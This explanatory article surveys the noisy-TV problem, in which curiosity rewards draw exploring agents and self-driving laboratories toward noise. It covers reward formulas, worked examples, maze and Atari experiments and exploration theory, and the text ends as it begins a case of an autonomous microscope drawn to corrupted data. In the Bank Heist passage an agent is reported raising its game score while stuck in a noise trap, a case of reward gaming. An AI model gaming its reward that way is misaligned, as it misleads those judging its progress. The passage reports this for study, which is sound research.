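# The noisy-TV problem in laboratories: how noise and false novelty distract curiosity-driven experiments

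## Curiosity rewards and why noise attracts them

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of programs that choose what to observe by how surprising it is. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. Where useful rewards are rare, designers often add a curiosity reward, a score that the agent gives itself for what it observes or learns, independent of any outside goal. The simplest such score grows with the agent's prediction error. This works well while the agent can learn to predict everything around it. But it can't learn to predict a television showing random pictures, so its errors stay large and it stays in front of the screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) still counted robust exploration amid such noise as an open problem.

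Laboratories now use related scores to decide which experiment to run next. Detector noise, uneven samples and drifting instruments can all raise a score that grows with surprise, just as a noisy television can.

### The experimental loop

A self-driving laboratory is equipment that chooses, runs and analyses experiments in a closed loop. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, divide the loop into six steps. The laboratory gathers initial data, fits a statistical model to them, scores the candidate experiments, selects the highest-scoring one, runs it, and adds the result to the data before refitting the model. The formula used for scoring is called the acquisition rule. The Autonomous Research System, an early self-driving laboratory, grew carbon nanotubes from vapour and measured them during growth. Its planning program used the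 measurements to choose the next growth conditions.

The model predicts a result for each untried condition and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. Most laboratories use a Gaussian process, a model that treats nearby conditions as likely to give similar results, so that its uncertainty is small close to measured points and large far from them. Wakabayashi and Otsuka write a single measurement as

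$$y = f(x) + \epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the experimental condition, $f(x)$ the underlying response of the material and $\epsilon$ random noise. The noise term covers more than the detector. It includes variation from sample to sample, fluctuation of the instrument and errors of the automated analysis.

An ordinary acquisition rule has a target, such as the highest conductivity, and takes uncertainty into account only because an untested region may hold something better. Such a rule sometimes selects a condition that the laboratory has already tested. Wakabayashi and Otsuka think this can be useful, since a repeat helps to estimate the noise, check reproducibility or confirm an apparent optimum. So a machine that keeps returning to one noisy condition is not necessarily stuck if the repeats serve one of these purposes.

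Electron microscopy shows why an experimenter might want a loop with no target. An image of the sample's structure is quick to take, but the spectra that reveal its physical behaviour are slow to collect, one location at a time, and the beam can damage the sample. A full grid may need thousands of measurements. Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues (2026) used one dataset of about 80 by 80 in *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy*. To steer the instrument towards a target, the operator must first reduce each spectrum to one number worth maximising, and in a complicated material nobody may know which number that is. Pratiush and colleagues therefore wanted to search for the range of behaviours in the sample, however weak each one is.

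*Operationalizing Serendipity* (2025) warns that autonomous experiments optimised for efficiency can easily miss accidental discoveries like Fleming's of penicillin and Becquerel's of radioactivity. A curiosity reward is one way to leave room for such discoveries, but an accident worth following and a fault in the equipment can both look like a large surprise.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The usual diagnosis of the noisy-TV problem rests on the distinction between irreducible and reducible uncertainty. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty is unpredictability that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. The outcome of a fair coin toss is irreducibly uncertain before the toss, but uncertainty about whether an unfamiliar coin is fair is reducible because repeated tosses can resolve it.

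A single prediction error mixes the two. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, take a standard decomposition from the literature on active learning, the study of how a learning program should pick its own training examples:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Noise is randomness in the outcome. Bias is the error that remains because the model has the wrong form, and variance is the error that comes from having seen too few examples. A curious agent should look for high variance, because further experience will reduce it. However, the agent observes only the total error, which can be large even when the variance is close to zero.

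The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is not firm. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve leaves some error however many points one collects. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools of thought about this error. One calls it irreducible because more data cannot remove it under the chosen model, while the other calls it reducible because a curved model would remove it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also treats the split as dependent on the model in many practical cases, since a richer model may find structure in apparent noise by tracking additional hidden variables. The paper makes an exception for processes such as radioactive decay, where the randomness comes from physical law itself.

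*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on both the uncertainty and the kind of data one can acquire. A single sample from a new source can sometimes remove ignorance that no number of further samples from the original source would. For example, a thousand more readings from a badly calibrated laboratory instrument won't correct its calibration error, but one reading from a second instrument may expose it.

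### Four curiosity rewards

The prediction-error reward is the gap between what the system's model predicted, $\hat y$, and what the system then observed, $y$:

$$r_{\text{error}} = (y - \hat y)^2.$$

The idea goes back to Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). He expected the reward to fade as the model learned. The controller would seek out situations that the model predicted badly, the model would learn from them, and as its errors shrank, the controller would get "bored" and move on. In a second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he described the flaw later called the noisy-TV problem. In a partly random environment, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep collecting reward even though the model cannot improve.

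Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the flaw in prediction-error rewards to a missing term. Their ideal objective is the information that an observation carries about how the environment really works. One part of this objective favours outcomes that the current model predicts poorly, and the other favours outcomes that a perfect model would predict well. Together they send the agent to places that are more predictable than its current model implies. A prediction-error reward keeps only the first part. This omission is harmless in a deterministic environment, but the reward fails in a stochastic one.

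Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward improvement. Learning progress is the fall in a model's prediction error brought about by new data:

$$r_{\text{progress}} = (y - \hat y_{\text{before}})^2 - (y - \hat y_{\text{after}})^2,$$

where the two predictions concern the same situation, before and after the model has learned from it. He tested a system of this type in a simulated world of 100 states, some of whose reactions were random. Its error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The comparison was with random search, so the experiment does not show how much better the new reward did than his earlier one.

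In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) had a robot divide its experiences into regions of similar situations and measure its learning progress within each region, averaged over many trials. Comparing the robot's recent errors with its earlier ones, whatever it was doing at the time, would reward it for switching to an easier situation. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, by Oudeyer and Kaplan, gives the example of a robot that stops watching a leaf in the wind and turns to a white wall. Its errors fall sharply, and it receives a high reward although it has learned nothing. A microscope that moved from a rough part of a sample to a smooth one would be rewarded in the same way. Placed on a baby's play mat, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's robot began with situations that were easy to learn, gradually shifted to harder ones and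 avoided those in which it could learn nothing.

Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about an unknown quantity $\theta$ from one more observation:

$$\text{IG} = H(\theta \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta \mid D, y)\big].$$

Here $D$ stands for the data so far, $H$ for entropy, a measure of how widely the system's beliefs are spread, and $\mathbb{E}_y$ for an average over the results that the measurement might give. Equivalently, information gain is the average distance between the beliefs before and after the result, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one result actually seen, that distance is called Bayesian surprise. Pure noise yields almost no information gain because it reveals almost nothing about $\theta$. Exact beliefs about the parameters of a large neural network are infeasible to compute, but Aubret and colleagues describe substitutes, such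 as training several models and rewarding the agent where their predictions disagree.

A novelty score dispenses with learning altogether and says how unlike earlier results a result is, whatever the reason for the difference. A common form is the mean distance to the $k$ most similar earlier results $y_1, \dots, y_k$:

$$r_{\text{novelty}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} |y - y_j|.$$

An acquisition rule has to score a measurement before anyone makes it, so Pratiush and colleagues replace $y$ with a random draw from the model's prediction. They compare this draw only with a selected "elite set" of earlier results. Where the model is very uncertain, the draws vary widely, and occasionally one is so far from everything seen before that the rule picks that location for the microscope to measure next.

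### Three reactions

A small calculation shows how much these rewards can differ. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the mean yields of three chemical reactions. Its initial belief about each mean has a variance of 1, in arbitrary units. The reactions differ only in their measurement noise, which has a variance of 0.01 for reaction A, 1 for reaction B and 100 for reaction C. All the distributions are normal, and the laboratory knows how noisy each reaction is.

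After $n$ measurements of a reaction with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the remaining variance of the laboratory's belief about the mean is

$$v_n = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n}.$$

The expected squared error of the next prediction is $v_n + \sigma^2$, where $v_n$ is the reducible part and $\sigma^2$ never changes. The expected learning progress from the next measurement is $v_n - v_{n+1}$, and the information gain is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + v_n/\sigma^2)$ in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

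| | Reaction A | Reaction B | Reaction C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Expected squared error at the start | 1.01 | 2 | 101 |
| Expected squared error after 20 measurements | 0.01 | 1.05 | 100.8 |
| Information gain of the first measurement (nats) | 2.31 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| Information gain after 20 measurements (nats) | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| Learning progress after 20 measurements | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

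A rule that maximises expected prediction error chooses reaction C first and keeps choosing it, because the expected error for C never falls below 100, while the expected error for the other two never exceeds 2, even before the laboratory has measured them. Maximising information gain reverses the ranking. One measurement of reaction A nearly settles its mean, but one measurement of reaction C hardly changes the estimate of its mean, because the noise is ten times as wide as the range of plausible means.

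Learning progress at first ranks the reactions in the same order as information gain, with 0.99 for the first measurement of reaction A, 0.5 for B and 0.01 for C. After ten measurements of each, however, reaction C ranks first, and after twenty it leads clearly. Reaction A has little learning progress left because its first measurement removed nearly all the uncertainty about its mean yield. The mean yield of reaction C is still almost as uncertain as at the start (the variance has fallen from 1 to 0.83), and each further measurement reduces the variance by a small, nearly constant amount. If the laboratory now follows learning progress alone, it measures reaction C another 95 times before reaction B ranks higher again.

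Those 95 measurements reduce the variance of the laboratory's belief about reaction C to 0.47. Unlike under prediction error, where the stay is endless, the attraction fades as the laboratory learns. The reward does not measure whether the knowledge is worth 95 experiments.

After twenty measurements, information gain still ranks reaction C last because it depends on the proportion by which a measurement reduces the remaining variance. The next measurement of reaction A would cut an already tiny variance by about 5 per cent, while the next measurement of reaction C would cut a large variance by less than 1 per cent. A laboratory that followed information gain alone would therefore measure reactions A and B about a hundred times each before it tried reaction C, and most of those measurements would only refine estimates that were already precise.

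So the scale used to measure error matters as much as the choice between error and progress. Hou and colleagues define learning progress on the logarithm of the error. Calculated from the logarithms of the expected errors, progress after twenty measurements is about 0.0023 for reaction A, 0.0021 for reaction B and 0.00007 for reaction C, so the noisy reaction is last again. They also prove that for normally distributed noise, under certain conditions, their reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

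Another remedy is to train the model to predict the noise as well and subtract it from the error, as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) do in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. With perfect estimates, only $v_n$ remains in the example. The rewards for the three reactions then all start at 1, and after twenty measurements of each they are 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.83. Reaction C again has the highest reward, this time because its mean is the least known of the three.

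The example is easier than a real laboratory because the noise variances are given. A working system has to estimate learning progress from its past errors, which vary widely for reaction C. Suppose it compares the average of 25 squared errors with the average of the next 25. The difference fluctuates by about 40 in either direction, while the true improvement over that stretch is little more than 0.1. A rule that picks the reaction with the largest apparent improvement will often pick one because of these fluctuations. Oudeyer and colleagues raised the same concern about progress measured from one experience to the next, which is one reason they smoothed their error curves over many trials.

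### Four kinds of attraction

"Noisy TV" is used loosely for several problems that need different remedies. The purest case is attraction to random outcomes, such as reaction C's scatter. Hou and colleagues distinguish noise that is present whatever the agent does from noise that the agent's own actions trigger, as when it holds the television's remote control. An agent that can adjust an instrument's settings can also trigger noise, because some settings make the readings noisier. Learning progress, information gain and the subtraction of predicted noise were all designed to handle random outcomes.

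Other outcomes follow laws, but the system cannot use those laws to predict them. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot that repeatedly runs fast into a wall because it cannot predict the bounce. Classical mechanics fully determines the bounce, but to compute it the robot would need exact knowledge of its own body and of the wall. The same problem arises when a model is too simple for its data, or when the cause of an effect lies outside what the sensors record or the equipment controls. The resulting errors affect the reward in the same way as randomness does. They may be what most interests a scientist, since a persistent error can mean that the theory is wrong, and a system that has learned to ignore them as noise will miss that evidence. Reducing these errors requires a better model or another sensor, which a curiosity reward does not provide.

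A system can also pursue outcomes that it can learn but that nobody needs to know. Schmidhuber (2010) described the aim of his theory as provoking events with previously unknown but learnable regularities. Many such regularities are useless, such as those in the fourth decimal place of reaction A's yield. Better estimates of noise do not help, because there may be no noise involved. Someone has to specify what is worth knowing, which brings back part of the target that the experimenter had hoped to do without.

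Last, some outcomes only look new. This is mainly a problem for novelty scores, which measure how far a result is from earlier ones but not why it differs. A smudge on a lens can make a result look as different from earlier ones as an unknown crystal phase would. Accurate measurements can also produce false novelty, since a compound missing from the system's records may have been in the literature for decades. To catch these cases, the laboratory has to check the measurement or look up what other people have already found.

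## A simulated maze with a television, and an alarm that could be inspected

The noisy television began as a thought experiment. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put one in a simulated maze. They had already trained agents on 48 Atari games with a prediction-error reward and no access to the game's score. Many of the agents learned to play well, and the researchers did not see any get stuck on noise, so they built an environment where noise should trap an agent.

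### The television and the remote control

The maze had nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. With this reward alone, the agent did not find the goal in any trial, so it never received a reward to learn from. With a curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

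Burda and colleagues then added the television, along with an action that switched it to a random channel, and learning slowed drastically. In long runs, however, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. These agents also earned the goal reward, which gave them a reason to leave the screen once they had found the goal. The experiment was small (the paper's curves generally average three runs) and was meant to illustrate the failure, so we can't infer from it how often noise causes trouble in environments that nobody designed to be noisy.

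A network condensed each image into a short list of numbers, called features, and the agent's reward was the error in predicting the next image's features, not its pixels. Burda and colleagues compared two kinds of features in the maze. Random features come from a network whose weights are random and never change. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to identify which action the agent took from the images before and after it. To do this, the network has to keep information about whatever the agent's actions affect, and it can discard the rest.

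Unlike random features, inverse-dynamics features filter for what the agent can influence, so they should help against a television that changes by itself. Its pictures carry no information about the agent's action, and the network can ignore them. But when the agent holds the remote control, a new picture is the best evidence that it pressed the button. The network encodes each image separately, so it can detect a change of channel only if the features record something about the picture on the screen. The filter therefore keeps the noise that the agent causes, and the agent can't predict the features of the next picture because the channel is random.

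Burda and colleagues add that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple, or an incomplete view of the environment can cause the same problem even when the environment isn't random. The designer of a maze knows that the television's channels are random, but an experimenter who sees a persistent error can't tell from the size of the reward which of these causes produced it.

In random network distillation, an early response that some of the same researchers proposed that year, a network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on the current image instead of predicting what happens next. That output is always the same for a given image, so the error should fall as images become familiar and can serve as a kind of novelty score. But a television with enough different pictures never becomes familiar. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the method in *Super Mario Bros.*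 and *Space Invaders* with an extra action that replaced the next frame with an unrelated photograph. Random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features both did well without the photographs and badly with them.

### Subtracting the noise

To subtract predicted noise from the error, Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a network with two outputs for every pixel, a predicted value $\hat y$ and a predicted variance $\hat\sigma^2$. The network learns by minimising

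$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\hat\sigma^2 .$$

Predicting a large variance shrinks the first term, which helps in front of the television, but it raises the second, so the network can't declare everything noisy. The curiosity reward is then the average over pixels of

$$(y-\hat y)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2 .$$

The average reward for watching noise depends on the constants $\lambda$ and $\eta$. The best variance for the network to predict is the average squared error divided by $\lambda$, so if both constants are 1, a fully trained network gives pure noise an average reward of zero. In the two games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 1 but set $\eta$ to 2. With ideal estimates, an agent watching the television would then lose reward on average, so the results of these tests reflect an aversion to noise as well as indifference to it. In a laboratory,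 such an aversion could keep an instrument away from noisy regions where there is still something to learn.

In simple grid mazes with four and six rooms, one action scrambled about half of the agent's next observation. Agents with the plain prediction-error reward visited far fewer places when this action was available, while the noise hardly affected agents that subtracted the predicted variance. When the photographs were present in the two video games, subtracting the variance also beat every other method tested in both.

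Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a trap built into the Atari game *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite. Each time the car enters a new maze, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse-dynamics features and a prediction-error reward kept driving in and out of mazes and dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the positions of the banks nor the explosions. Its game score went up, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. With the noise subtracted, the car visited more of the maze but scored worse, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

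The method assumes that the network can distinguish noise from its own ignorance, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. Variance estimates are least reliable on data unlike the training data, and a curious agent is supposed to seek out such data. The method also assumes that the noise is normally distributed.

### Judging the outcome in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) starts from a bet on a hidden die. You bet on six and lose. You couldn't have predicted this, but afterwards you can infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which explains the loss if you know the rules. You have nothing more to learn from betting. If you didn't know the rules, the roll would not explain the loss, and further bets might teach you something. So the agent should measure how well it can explain an outcome once it knows what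 happened by chance, rather than estimate the noise.

Three networks put this into practice. A generator looks at the situation $x$, the action $a$ and the outcome $y$, and writes a summary $z$ that should contain only what chance contributed. A reconstructor $f$ then has to rebuild the outcome from $x$, $a$ and $z$. There is an easy way to cheat: if $z$ simply copied the outcome, the reconstruction would always be perfect, and the agent would lose interest even in things it could learn. A critic therefore checks whether $z$ gives away anything about the situation and the action. It does so by trying to pick out the summary that belongs to a given situation from a batch of summaries taken from elsewhere. The ideal reward averages the following quantity over possible outcomes:

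$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\lVert y - f(x,a,z)\rVert^2 + \ln\frac{p(z\mid x,a)}{p(z)} .$$

The first term is what remains unexplained in hindsight. The second, which the critic estimates, measures how much $z$ depends on the situation and the action.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is small enough, this reward never falls below the distance between the real environment and the agent's model of it, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. So the reward can't vanish while the model is still wrong, but it does vanish at the end of learning if the networks can represent the true environment. That is a strong condition outside a simulation. The critic's estimate also becomes exact only with an ideally trained critic and unlimited batches.

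The researchers added the hindsight method to BYOL-Explore, an earlier curiosity method that rewards errors in predicting a learned summary of the next observation. They tested BYOL-Explore with and without hindsight in a small maze under four conditions. Without noise, both versions explored the whole maze. When obstacles moved at random, the original version rarely got beyond the first two of four checkpoints, and it also did worse when random pixels covered a quarter of the images. In the last condition, random pixels appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing, and the original version did so endlessly. Random network distillation, another curiosity method, also did much worse. The version with hindsight explored as well as it had without noise.

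The version with hindsight also did well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of connected dungeon rooms in which points are rare. Jarrett and colleagues made the game random by having it sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of the chosen one. Without the game's score, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost at once, while the version with hindsight found most of the rooms. Counting rooms measures exploration directly. The results in *Bank Heist* are harder to interpret. The version with hindsight scored far higher than BYOL-Explore, but Jarrett and colleagues used the game score to measure exploration, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that being trapped can raise that score.

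### Comparing new errors with old ones

Learning progress monitoring, the method of Hou and colleagues, uses two networks. The first predicts the next observation. The second, the error model, predicts how large the first network's error was before its latest update, given the current observation and action. If $g$ is that predicted logarithmic error, the reward is

$$r = g(x,a) - \ln\,(y-\hat y)^2 ,$$

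with the squared error averaged over pixels. The agent records its recent errors in a queue of fixed length and retrains both networks at regular intervals. Until the queue is full it receives no curiosity reward.

At the television, the old and new errors are equally large on average, so the reward averages zero. A single reward can still be positive or negative, because the second term depends on which picture happened to appear. A simpler design would keep a copy of the old network and run it on the same observation. Hou and colleagues show that comparing the two errors on a single observation can give a negative result even when the model has gained information, so they use an expected error for the old model. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. This lower bound does not guarantee that the more informative of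 two experiences earns the larger reward.

In a test with handwritten digits, some images were followed by an exact copy of themselves and others by a random digit. The rewards for both kinds fell to zero after about 150 training steps. With noise subtraction, this took about 400 steps. Until then, the rewards for the two kinds differed and would have drawn an agent to the random digits. In a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, agents rewarded for learning progress visited 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when the idle action triggered random photographs. No other method reached as many states in either case. Without noise, a rival method visited slightly more.

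Another test used a simulated car in a valley. Hou and colleagues gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and displayed random numbers when switched on. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited.

| Curiosity reward | Cells visited without noise (%) | Cells visited with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
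| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

Inverse-dynamics features again failed once the agent controlled the noise. Learning progress lost the least, but it led disagreement among models by only six points, with five runs per method and a spread larger than that lead. It also explored less than disagreement when there was no noise, so robustness to noise may mean less exploration in quiet conditions. Noise subtraction did badly even in the quiet version, which suggests that either the method or its settings suited this task poorly.

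The three repairs respond differently to the other causes of persistent error that Burda and colleagues named. If the model is too simple, noise subtraction would treat the leftover error as variance, and learning progress monitoring would find no improvement, so both agents would move on. The hindsight method would keep rewarding the error, because it penalizes putting a misfit that depends on the situation into $z$, and the agent could be trapped as before. If the error instead comes from an unrecorded variable that fluctuates independently of everything the agent observes, all three rewards should fade, even if that variable is what a chemist would most want to find.

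### How much time a novelty bonus still wastes

Novelty rewards with no fix for the noisy-TV problem remain in common use. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured the harm done by one of them. Their maze had four rooms, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In a third room, off to the side, an extra coordinate of the agent's position jumped to a random value at every step, outside the agent's control. One agent received a reward at the goal plus a novelty bonus from random network distillation. The other, a goal-conditioned agent, was given a description of the goal from the outset and headed for places that resembled the goal in its learned representation.

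The agent with the novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room, and kept doing so after it found the goal. The noise increased the number of distinguishable cells in the maze from 121 to 371. The agent with the bonus visited 91 per cent of them, about 338 cells, so at least 217 of those existed only because of the noise. The goal-conditioned agent visited 36 per cent of the 371 cells.

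The noise had a much smaller effect on success at the task. It lowered the success rate by about 11 per cent from 90 per cent for the agent with the bonus, and by about 8 per cent from 98 per cent for the goal-conditioned agent. Wasted steps matter little in a simulation, but on a microscope each one would be a measurement. The goal-conditioned agent cannot replace curiosity, though, because someone has to know the goal.

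*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test. The agent carried the television through a maze and could watch fresh white noise at any moment. An agent with no curiosity reward scored about 0.85 on average. Only one curious agent did better, at 0.9, and the others did worse. The successful agent combined random network distillation with a memory of its earlier surprises, and earned a reward only when a new surprise did not resemble the old ones.

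### The alarm

A trained agent can fail because its reward is wrong or because its training was poor, and these experiments do not fully separate the two causes. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) left out training and asked what an agent would do if it maximised its reward perfectly.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays off. In play mode, it isn't told this, but the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and colours. The colours are random and the agent already knows the rule that produces them, so it can learn nothing from the display. The agent can observe the alarm in both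 modes. Before it starts, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to the second, and so on.

To decide which choice explores better, Viteri and colleagues ask whether one agent's record could be used to fabricate another's. An agent that inspected could fabricate everything a playing agent would have seen, by tossing coins for the colours and copying its own alarm observations. A playing agent can't fabricate the inspecting agent's record. If it has heard nothing for a million steps, its record would be the same whether the machine never rings or rings at step two million. Any rule for guessing what an inspection would have shown will therefore be wrong at least half the time on one of those two machines. In general, an agent that inspects with probability $s$ can't get its worst-case error below $(1-s)/2$, however long it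 watches.

Inspection is therefore the better choice by this standard, but agents maximizing several well-known rewards would skip it. A count-based reward, for example, gives $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for an observation that has occurred $N$ times before. After inspection the agent sees the same blank reading with at most two exceptions in its whole history, whereas at the display it sees a mixture of readings. By the bounds in the proof, an inspecting agent receives at most 202 units of reward over 10,000 steps, while an agent that keeps pressing one button receives at least 278. Under this reward, every optimal policy skips inspection in runs of 64 steps or more.

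The prediction-error reward here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it saw. The agent receives one bit each time the display updates with a random colour, and nothing when the display is dark. Skipping the inspection also makes the alarm more surprising, because the agent knows less about it. The first alarm observation gives an average reward of 0.81 bits if the agent did not inspect and 0.5 bits if it did. If the agent discounts future rewards at all, the optimal policies are exactly those that never inspect.

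Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence a later observation. It is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the observation at the end of it, where mutual information is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A curiosity reward based on empowerment leads the agent to places where it has control. On this machine, the buttons determine the digit on the live display, which gives one bit of empowerment, but nothing the agent does affects the alarm or a dark display. Optimal policies again never inspect the alarm. The random colours do not add to empowerment, so noise does not explain this result. The agent keeps a control whose effect it already understands, as an experimenter might keep turning a knob because the needle moves.

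The playing agent can still watch the alarm, and silence is evidence that it will never ring. After ten silent observations, the probability that the alarm will ever ring has fallen from 1/2 to about one in a thousand. By the agent's own beliefs, then, skipping the inspection mainly delays the agent's learning. The permanent error of one half appears only under the worst-case standard, which requires a method to work on every possible machine, however late its alarm rings. Readers who trust the agent's initial probabilities may find that standard too strict.

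### Rewards for changes in belief

Information gain does better, because the policies that maximise it always inspect the alarm, for any fixed number of steps and any discounting of later rewards. The exception is when information gain is summed for ever without discounting. Watching the alarm indefinitely then removes all of the initial two bits of uncertainty on average, so every policy earns the same total and the reward no longer favours inspecting over waiting.

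Other rewards are also based on changes in the agent's beliefs but measure the change differently. Some of these fail for reasons that do not depend on the worst-case standard. Viteri and colleagues describe a second environment with four unknown bits, and so sixteen equally likely possibilities. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The total rewards, without discounting, are as follows.

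| Reward for a change in belief | All four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities (Hellinger) | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

The last row is easy to check. Learning one bit rules out half of the remaining possibilities and doubles the probability of the others, so the sizes of the changes add up to 1, and learning three bits one at a time earns 3. If all four bits arrive together, one probability rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen fall from 1/16 to 0, so the changes add up to only 15/8. The agent earns more for learning three bits one at a time than for learning four at once because this reward depends on the intermediate beliefs. Expected information gain and the squared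 changes don't have this flaw, because their totals depend only on the initial and final beliefs.

A third example concerns compression progress, a measure Schmidhuber proposed that rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of its data. The agent has two buttons. One reveals an unknown bit about the world, and the other produces a coin toss. After either press, the machine repeats the same bit forever. Both records are a random bit followed by copies of it, so a score based only on the record can't be used to distinguish the informative button from the useless one. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any program that computes such a score, fixed in advance, the buttons can be wired so that some optimal policy presses the useless one. A program given the wiring could avoid this problem. The same limitation applies in laboratories, where a score computed from the data stream alone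 leaves out the knowledge of the apparatus that makes a reading informative.

### When cumulative information succeeds

Viteri and colleagues also prove that the undiscounted total of information gain ranks policies correctly if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each of them some probability. Whenever one policy explores strictly better than another, it has a strictly higher total. If some available policy yields a record that can stand in for all others, the policies with the highest total are exactly those that yield such a record. The same holds for the squared changes and for any other continuous, strictly convex score of the final beliefs. Strict convexity means roughly that splitting an opinion further into better-informed ones always raises the score on average.

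With infinitely many worlds, the result needs more conditions. It holds if the agent gives every world some probability, its initial uncertainty is finite, and the set of worlds is compact, meaning that every sequence of worlds has a subsequence that approaches a world in the set. The set of possible alarm machines is not compact. Machines whose alarms ring later and later approach a machine on which inspection indicates that the alarm will ring, but it never does, and no such machine is in the set.

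Even a correct ranking does not ensure that an agent can learn everything. Another of their examples has two unknown bits and only one chance to read either, as when a test destroys the sample. No policy can then reveal everything the others could, so maximizing the reward can only produce a compromise.

The paper also constructs a score that ranks policies correctly for any set of worlds. The score adds up how badly a policy's record would reproduce each possible alternative. No general algorithm can compute such a score. Simplified versions for very short experiments gave mixed results. One had a lower worst-case error than the squared-change reward in 18 of 22 small sets of worlds, but an earlier benchmark had produced no wins.

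All these theorems describe only optimal policies. A real agent may try inspection many times during training, so its training history can contain evidence that its final policy would never collect. It may also never find the optimal policy. In Burda and colleagues' maze, longer training sometimes got agents past the television, but those agents had a goal reward. With only a count-based, prediction-error or empowerment reward on the alarm machine, better training would bring the agent closer to a policy that never inspects.

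## An autonomous microscope that sought out corrupted measurements

In 2025, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave an autonomous microscope a reward for prediction error, similar to the one that had kept Burda and colleagues' agents watching a television. They warned that an area of pure noise might trap the microscope in the same way. A year later, mostly the same team tested this by deliberately corrupting part of a dataset. Their curiosity-driven program collected more and more of the corrupted measurements, and its model performed worse than one trained on randomly chosen points.

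### Predicting a spectrum from an image

An atomic force microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface on the end of a small flexible arm, the cantilever. The sample was a thin film of lead titanate, a ferroelectric, meaning it has a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. Thin domain walls separate the film's domains, regions where the polarisation points in one direction. When the tip applies an alternating voltage, the film under it swells and shrinks slightly, which shakes the cantilever. The strength and timing of this motion depend on the local polarisation, so a scan maps the domains.

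The picture does not show how the polarisation at each spot responds to a voltage applied to reverse it. To measure that, the microscope holds the tip over one spot, steps a steady voltage up and down, and records the vibration at each step. The polarisation reverses at one voltage on the way up and at another on the way down, so the plotted response forms a loop. The researchers call the whole record a spectrum. As in electron microscopy, these spectra are slow to collect, and taking too many can permanently damage the tip or the sample.

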